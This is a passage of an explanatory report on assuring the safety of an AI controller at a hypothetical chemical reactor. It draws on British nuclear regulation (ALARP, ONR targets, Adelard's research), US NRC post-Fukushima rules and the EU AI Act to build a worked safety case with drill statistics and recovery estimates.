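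The 450 drills calculated earlier would themselves train the crews. Each of the five crews would do 90 drills in seven and a half months and, by the end, would be far better prepared than people who face a real error once every three years. If the drills then stopped, the result would be weak evidence of how the crews would perform two years later.

One solution is to test the equipment often and the people less often, at a rate the plant can sustain for as long as it uses the controller. If each crew has one unannounced drill every three months, the plant gets 20 a year. By the rule of three, 20 successes support only an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%, on the share of errors corrected too late, which is far from 1 in 150. But if the plant also has the emergency cooling valve that fails 1 time in 50, the expected damage is at most

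1.5 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.0045 a year

which is less than half the owner's limit. The crews no longer have to be nearly perfect, provided that the valve opens early enough and shares no weak point with the controller, the alarm or the crew's displays.

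## What nuclear regulators and the EU AI Act ask for

With an emergency valve and quarterly drills, the reactor should have at most 0.0045 damaging overheatings a year, less than half the owner's limit. A regulator could still reject the controller, because the owner chose that limit and the law may require more. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience in weighing prevention against recovery. In 2026 research for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard considered how prevention and recovery might apply to AI.

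### Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

The operator of a British nuclear site must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets goal-based duties like this one, which usually leave operators free to choose how they comply. The operator defends its choices in a safety case, and ONR judges whether they are adequate. The Health and Safety Executive would regulate the invented chemical plant under the same Act.

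The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rockfall. The Court of Appeal ruled that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may skip a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a damaging overheating at the reactor does £10 million of harm, and a new flow meter would halve the expected number of these overheatings, now 0.0045 a year. Over 20 years the meter would prevent an expected 0.045 overheatings, a benefit of £450,000. If the meter costs £50,000, the owner must fit it, even though the plant is already within the owner's limit. If it costs £600,000, the cost exceeds the benefit, but probably not grossly, so the owner would still have to fit it. If it costs £20 million, the owner could refuse.

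Prevention and recovery both count as ways to reduce risk, but they do not rank equally. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which inspectors use to judge safety cases, put passive features first because they work without a control system or a person. Automatic equipment comes next, then equipment that operators have to start, then procedures, and finally measures that only limit the harm. At the reactor, pipework that guarantees a minimum flow of coolant would rank above the emergency valve, which would rank above action by the crew.

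British nuclear designers also follow a convention that a plant should protect itself for about 30 minutes after a fault without human help. The chemical reactor's operators have only 12 minutes, so on a nuclear site a safety case that relied mainly on the crew would probably fail, even after 450 perfect drills. The valve would have to be the main safeguard, with the crew as a backup.

### Numerical targets and defence in depth

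ONR also has event-based numerical targets for the frequency of faults, radiation doses and the risks to workers and the public. Most have two values, a Basic Safety Level and a much stricter Basic Safety Objective. For someone living near a site, the level is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from an accident there, and the objective is 1 in a million. For accidents that kill at least 100 people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. ONR has published a draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), for consultation, so the targets may change.

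Neither value is a strict pass-or-fail limit. According to Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, operators have been able to exceed a Basic Safety Level since the 2006 edition if they make an extremely robust case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), unless the level is also a legal limit. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, a European reactor design adapted for Britain, equates the objective with a risk that regulators regard as "broadly acceptable". Inspectors do not usually press for improvements when the risk is below the objective, but the operator still has to make any that are reasonably practicable.

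An AI system's trial record cannot demonstrate such low risks. By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a failure. The operator therefore has to combine the AI with other protection. British regulators expect this anyway under the principle of defence in depth, which requires a plant to have several independent layers of protection, so that each can stop a fault that got past the one before.

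| Level | Purpose | Equivalent at the chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | A well-tested controller and cautious recipes |
| 2 | Detect and correct abnormal operation | The alarm and the crew |
| 3 | Control the faults that designers planned for | The emergency cooling valve |
| 4 | Limit an accident that exceeds those plans | Venting the vessel into a catch tank |
| 5 | Protect people after a release | Evacuating the site and warning neighbours |

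Every level after the first involves recovering from a failure or limiting its harm. An operator has to provide these levels even if level 1 hardly ever fails, and cannot neglect level 1 because the others work well.

ONR describes severe accident analysis, at level 4, as predominantly deterministic. In deterministic analysis, analysts assume a severe accident has happened and work out what follows, rather than estimating how likely it is. The results help engineers design containment structures and help operators plan their response. Probabilistic analysis complements this work, particularly for power reactors.

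### Adelard's risk model for AI

Adelard's route map names recoverability and resilience as a possible basis for regulatory decisions, but does not define them or explain how to measure them. Most of its risk model concerns autonomy, consequence and detectability. Adelard gives relative ratings, with AI that only informs or advises as low risk, AI with limited control as medium and fully autonomous AI as high. It notes that an absolute level of risk would have to include the severity and likelihood of hazardous events, and that even AI that only advises could be very risky if it misled operators about a critical decision.

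A further table combines the effect of a failure on safety with how easily people or monitors can detect it.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

If the chemical reactor's controller shut off the cooling completely, the failure would be detectable and have a significant impact, so the risk would be medium. A cooling setting 5% too low could also cause damage but would look normal, so the risk would be high. An independent instrument that compares the coolant flow with the recipe could lower the second risk from high to medium without making the failure any less likely. The table therefore assigns a lower risk to failures that can be detected, and detection is one part of recovery.

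Adelard deliberately leaves the frequency of failures out of its rating. It might be very hard to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail on inputs unlike its training data, and the figure could change whenever someone retrains the system. Leaving frequency out is reasonable for a first judgement, but it gives a controller that errs every day the same rating as one that errs once a century. Adelard partly makes up for this by warning that frequent failures can stress operators and other equipment even when the AI has no safety role.

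The table also leaves out time. Adelard counts a failure as detectable if someone would probably notice it at once or soon afterwards. For the reactor, "soon" has to mean within 5 minutes, so an assessor who uses the table should write the time limit beside it.

Adelard considers recovery after these ratings, listing "the controllability of failure and recovery by other systems or operators" among several additional factors that can raise or lower the risk. Recoverability is more prominent in Adelard's announcement of the research than in the route map, because the announcement mentions "failure detectability, consequence and recoverability" together.

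Recovery appears again in a proposed order for introducing AI, which starts with the simplest and least critical systems.

| Type of AI system | Main argument for its safety |
|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk, such as predicting maintenance | Its failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Some safety role, and easy to keep within limits | Monitors and hard limits catch most failures |
| Some safety role, but hard to keep within limits | The consequences are tolerable, for example because the system has a safe state |
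| Safety-critical | The operator restricts the AI tightly and shows that the risk is ALARP |

In the third row, Adelard includes "the recovery, or resilience of the system" when judging whether the consequences are tolerable. This is the closest the route map comes to using recovery as a criterion, and it applies to systems whose behaviour is difficult to monitor. This is a problem because a safe state is useful only if something detects the failure and triggers it. Adelard suggests that a simpler, more understandable AI model could check the main one and veto unsafe outputs. An assessor would then need evidence that the two models do not make the same mistakes.

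### How an operator could justify using AI

Adelard's longer characterisation report gives more practical help with the safety case. Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. British nuclear operators usually justify software by demonstrating excellent development and then having independent assessors check the result. For AI, good practice in development is still unsettled, and independent testing can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The justification must therefore come mainly from the wider system, and Adelard describes three claims an operator could make:

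- The plant can tolerate any output the AI produces.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people would prevent it.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but it prevents or reduces greater risks.

An operator can use different claims for different hazards. The reactor's case mostly uses the second claim, although pipework that guaranteed enough coolant would support the first.

Even if a plant can tolerate every possible output of an AI system, the operator still has to show that the system is better than a conventional alternative. Adelard points out that a random number generator could be equally safe within the same limits. Recoverability is therefore limited as a criterion, because an excellent fallback may show that an AI system is tolerable without showing a good reason to use it.

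Recovering from an AI system's failure can itself be dangerous. Adelard considers AI that takes over a task from a worker, perhaps to spare them exposure to radiation. If dealing with the AI's failures is far more hazardous than the original task, the operator would need so much confidence in the AI that they probably couldn't justify using it. A robot that spares workers a small dose every day could do more harm than good if they have to enter a much more radioactive area whenever it gets stuck.

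Adelard also says every monitor needs a recovery strategy, in which the system reaches a safe state, hands over to something else, or both. Adelard expects that handovers will usually be to a person, because a conventional system that could do the AI's job would probably make the AI unnecessary. But a backup may not need to do the whole job. The reactor's emergency valve, for example, can keep the vessel cool even though it cannot run a batch well. Adelard warns that adding a human supervisor is not necessarily enough. Where people have to take over, the operator needs evidence that they can, as in the takeover analysis for small reactors.

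Adelard advises against treating an AI system's own confidence score as a probability or using it to calculate reliability. For example, if the reactor's controller reports 99% confidence in a setting, the assessor should not enter a 1% failure rate in the event tree on that basis.

### What status the reports have

Adelard wrote both reports under contract, and ONR publishes them on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page as research, not as regulation or official guidance. An operator can therefore use their arguments but cannot claim compliance with them. Adelard considers the British nuclear industry to be early in the route map's first phase, which covers one to two years of research. Updating ONR's principles and guidance belongs to the next phase. In an earlier report, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard found the principles strong but thought the guidance would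 need interpretation for AI.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is the regulator's own account of its discussions with nuclear companies about AI proposals, though it is not a formal regulatory position either. Its cautious summary of Adelard's research is that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. ONR adds that it now sees signs that good system design may make it possible to demonstrate safety adequately for some applications.

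One proposal would use AI to inspect radiographs of welds for defects. A radiographer would review every film the AI flagged as showing a defect that needs action, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is to detect at least 90% of such defects, with 95% confidence. Testers could support that figure by running the AI on 29 defective welds, if it found every defect.

The target still allows the AI to miss 10 defects in every 100. If the radiographer checks 5% of the cleared films and spots every defect in them, the check will find an average of 0.5 of those 10 missed defects. Because the review is much better at correcting false alarms than at catching missed defects, the safety case needs other protection against a weak weld. ONR notes that the inspection is one of several independent layers of protection.

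ONR also suggests starting with stricter controls, which an operator could relax as it learns how often the AI fails. This is sensible if the operator decides beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing them. Otherwise, managers might take a first year with few incidents as a reason to remove the safeguards, when the safeguards were preventing incidents.

### Coping with more than a plant's design allows for

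American nuclear regulators have gone further in requiring recovery whatever the cause of an accident. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Order EA-12-049, which requires plants to prepare for a natural disaster beyond their design basis, the conditions their designers planned for. After losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water, a plant must still be able to cool the core and spent fuel and keep containment working for every reactor on the site at once.

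Operators respond in three phases. They begin with installed equipment, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in enough outside help to continue indefinitely. In 2019 the NRC added these requirements to its general regulations as 10 CFR 50.155.

Operators start by assuming that the plant has lost power and cooling, so they do not have to estimate how likely the disaster is. British banks similarly set impact tolerances without considering the cause of a disruption. But the plant's portable equipment still has to survive the disaster. The 2019 rule requires reasonable protection against natural hazards as large as those in the plant's original design basis. NRC staff had proposed requirements based on newer estimates of floods and earthquakes, but the commissioners removed them in a 3–2 vote. So a flood larger than the designers expected could, in principle,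 disable both the normal cooling and the pumps meant to replace it.

Once plants had bought this equipment, their owners wanted credit for it in probabilistic assessments. In 2016, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, proposed ways to calculate that credit. NRC staff responded in 2017 that there was too little data on how often portable equipment fails, and that existing methods of estimating human error did not properly cover tasks such as hauling a pump into place after a disaster. The staff updated their assessment in 2022, after the industry had collected failure data and developed better methods. The data suggested that portable equipment was less reliable than permanently installed equipment.

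Giving too much credit for recovery could weaken prevention. Suppose a plant loses all power and normal cooling once in 50,000 years. If crews fail to connect the portable equipment in time on 1 occasion in 10, the core is damaged once in 500,000 years. If they fail half the time, it is damaged once in 100,000 years. An owner might use the lower risk estimate to argue for keeping a permanent generator out of service longer during repairs.

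The same dispute could easily arise over AI. A regulator can require a manual fallback because it would help in accidents that nobody foresaw, and still refuse to let the owner claim that the fallback works 99% of the time. The owner needs measured evidence of the fallback's reliability only when using it to justify something else, such as a less reliable controller.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk in event-based terms, as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Recovery can reduce either. For example, an operator can make harm less likely by correcting a wrong setting in time, or less severe by limiting overheating.

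Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before adding new uses of AI to the high-risk list in Annex III. One factor is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", but outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Another is whether a person can override the AI before it does harm.

This exclusion prevents a company from arguing that an injury is minor because the patient recovered, or that restoring a deleted record undoes the harm its loss caused. It is also rather blunt, because if an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the outcome may still count as irreversible if it affected a fundamental right, even if an official corrects the decision an hour later. But the exclusion applies to outcomes, so recovery still matters when it prevents harm, as when the crew corrects a wrong cooling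 setting within 12 minutes, before it harms anyone's health or safety.

Once a system is high-risk, its provider has duties that draw on both criteria.

| Article | Main duties | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, reduce them by design where feasible, and test against thresholds set in advance | Event-based risk |
| 14, human oversight | Enable people to notice anomalies, resist automation bias, override the AI and stop it in a safe state | Recoverability |
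| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, possibly with backups or fail-safe plans | Robustness and resilience |

Under Article 9, the provider must judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk to be acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to ONR's targets, and it does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. A stop button could meet the requirement in Article 14 and still be useless if the operator needs 13 minutes to realise it should be pressed. An assessor therefore has to set a time limit for intervention and test whether it can be met.

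Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI that is built into regulated products or serves as their safety component. The definition of risk has applied since February 2025.

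The infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI safety component at a nuclear power station might therefore count as high-risk. A chemical plant does not fit that entry, but if the chemical reactor were in the EU, its controller could still be high-risk under the rules for products such as pressure equipment. The owner would need legal advice, especially because the Omnibus also amended the EU's machinery regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

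### A safety case for the reactor

In discussions with nuclear companies, ONR used a model safety case with three claims: that the operator has defined the requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. The reactor's owner can use the same structure and add an ALARP claim. The owner would then conclude that the reactor will have at most 0.01 damaging overheatings a year, and that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce this further.

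1. The owner has defined what the controller and its safeguards must do. The evidence is a hazard analysis, the measured heat output of every approved recipe, and a test showing that the crew or the valve must increase the cooling within 9 minutes, since it takes 3 more to work.
2. The plant meets the limit now. The evidence is the trial batches, the takeover drills, tests of the valve and a search for anything that the safeguards share.
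3. The plant will continue to meet the limit. Each crew has an unannounced drill every three months, and the owner repeats the trials after retraining the controller. If the controller makes five wrong settings in a year, the owner withdraws it, because that would happen less than 2% of the time at the claimed rate of 1.5.
4. The risk is ALARP. The evidence is a comparison with a conventional controller, and a list of further safeguards with the cost and benefit of each.

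The second claim depends on the estimate of 0.0045 overheatings a year, which assumes that the crew and the valve fail independently. The table shows how much each figure used in that estimate could rise, with the others unchanged, before the total exceeded the owner's limit.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Figure used | Highest figure within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings | 1,000 faultless batches | 1.5 a year | 3.3 a year |
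| Crew corrects them too late | 20 successful drills | 15% | 33% |
| Valve fails to open | 150 successful tests | 1 in 50 | 1 in 23 |
| One fault defeats both the crew and the valve | Design review and drills with shared parts disabled | None | About 1 in 270 wrong settings |

The first row is event-based evidence, and the next two measure recovery. All three leave some room for error. Two late drills in 20 would raise the upper bound for the crew to about 28%, which is still low enough, but three would raise it to about 34%, which is slightly too high. Each figure is a 95% bound, so confidence in all three together could be as low as 85%, but the limit would be broken only if the true values were considerably worse than the ones the owner used.

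**The weakest claim is that no single fault will defeat both the crew and the valve.** If a faulty sensor, a power cut or a bad software update defeated both in only 1 of every 270 wrong settings, it would use up all the remaining margin. By the rule of three, the owner would need to see about 810 wrong settings without such a fault to rule this out, which would take 540 years at 1.5 wrong settings a year. Drills cannot rule it out either, because they cover only the shared faults that testers thought of.

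The owner should therefore spend the next part of the safety budget on this claim instead of on more trial batches or drills. One option is a valve that opens when heat expands a material inside it, like the thermostat in a car engine, and needs no electricity, software or shared sensor. Pipework that guaranteed enough coolant would be better, because the case would no longer depend on the crew and the valve failing independently. The ALARP duty requires the owner to install it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk.
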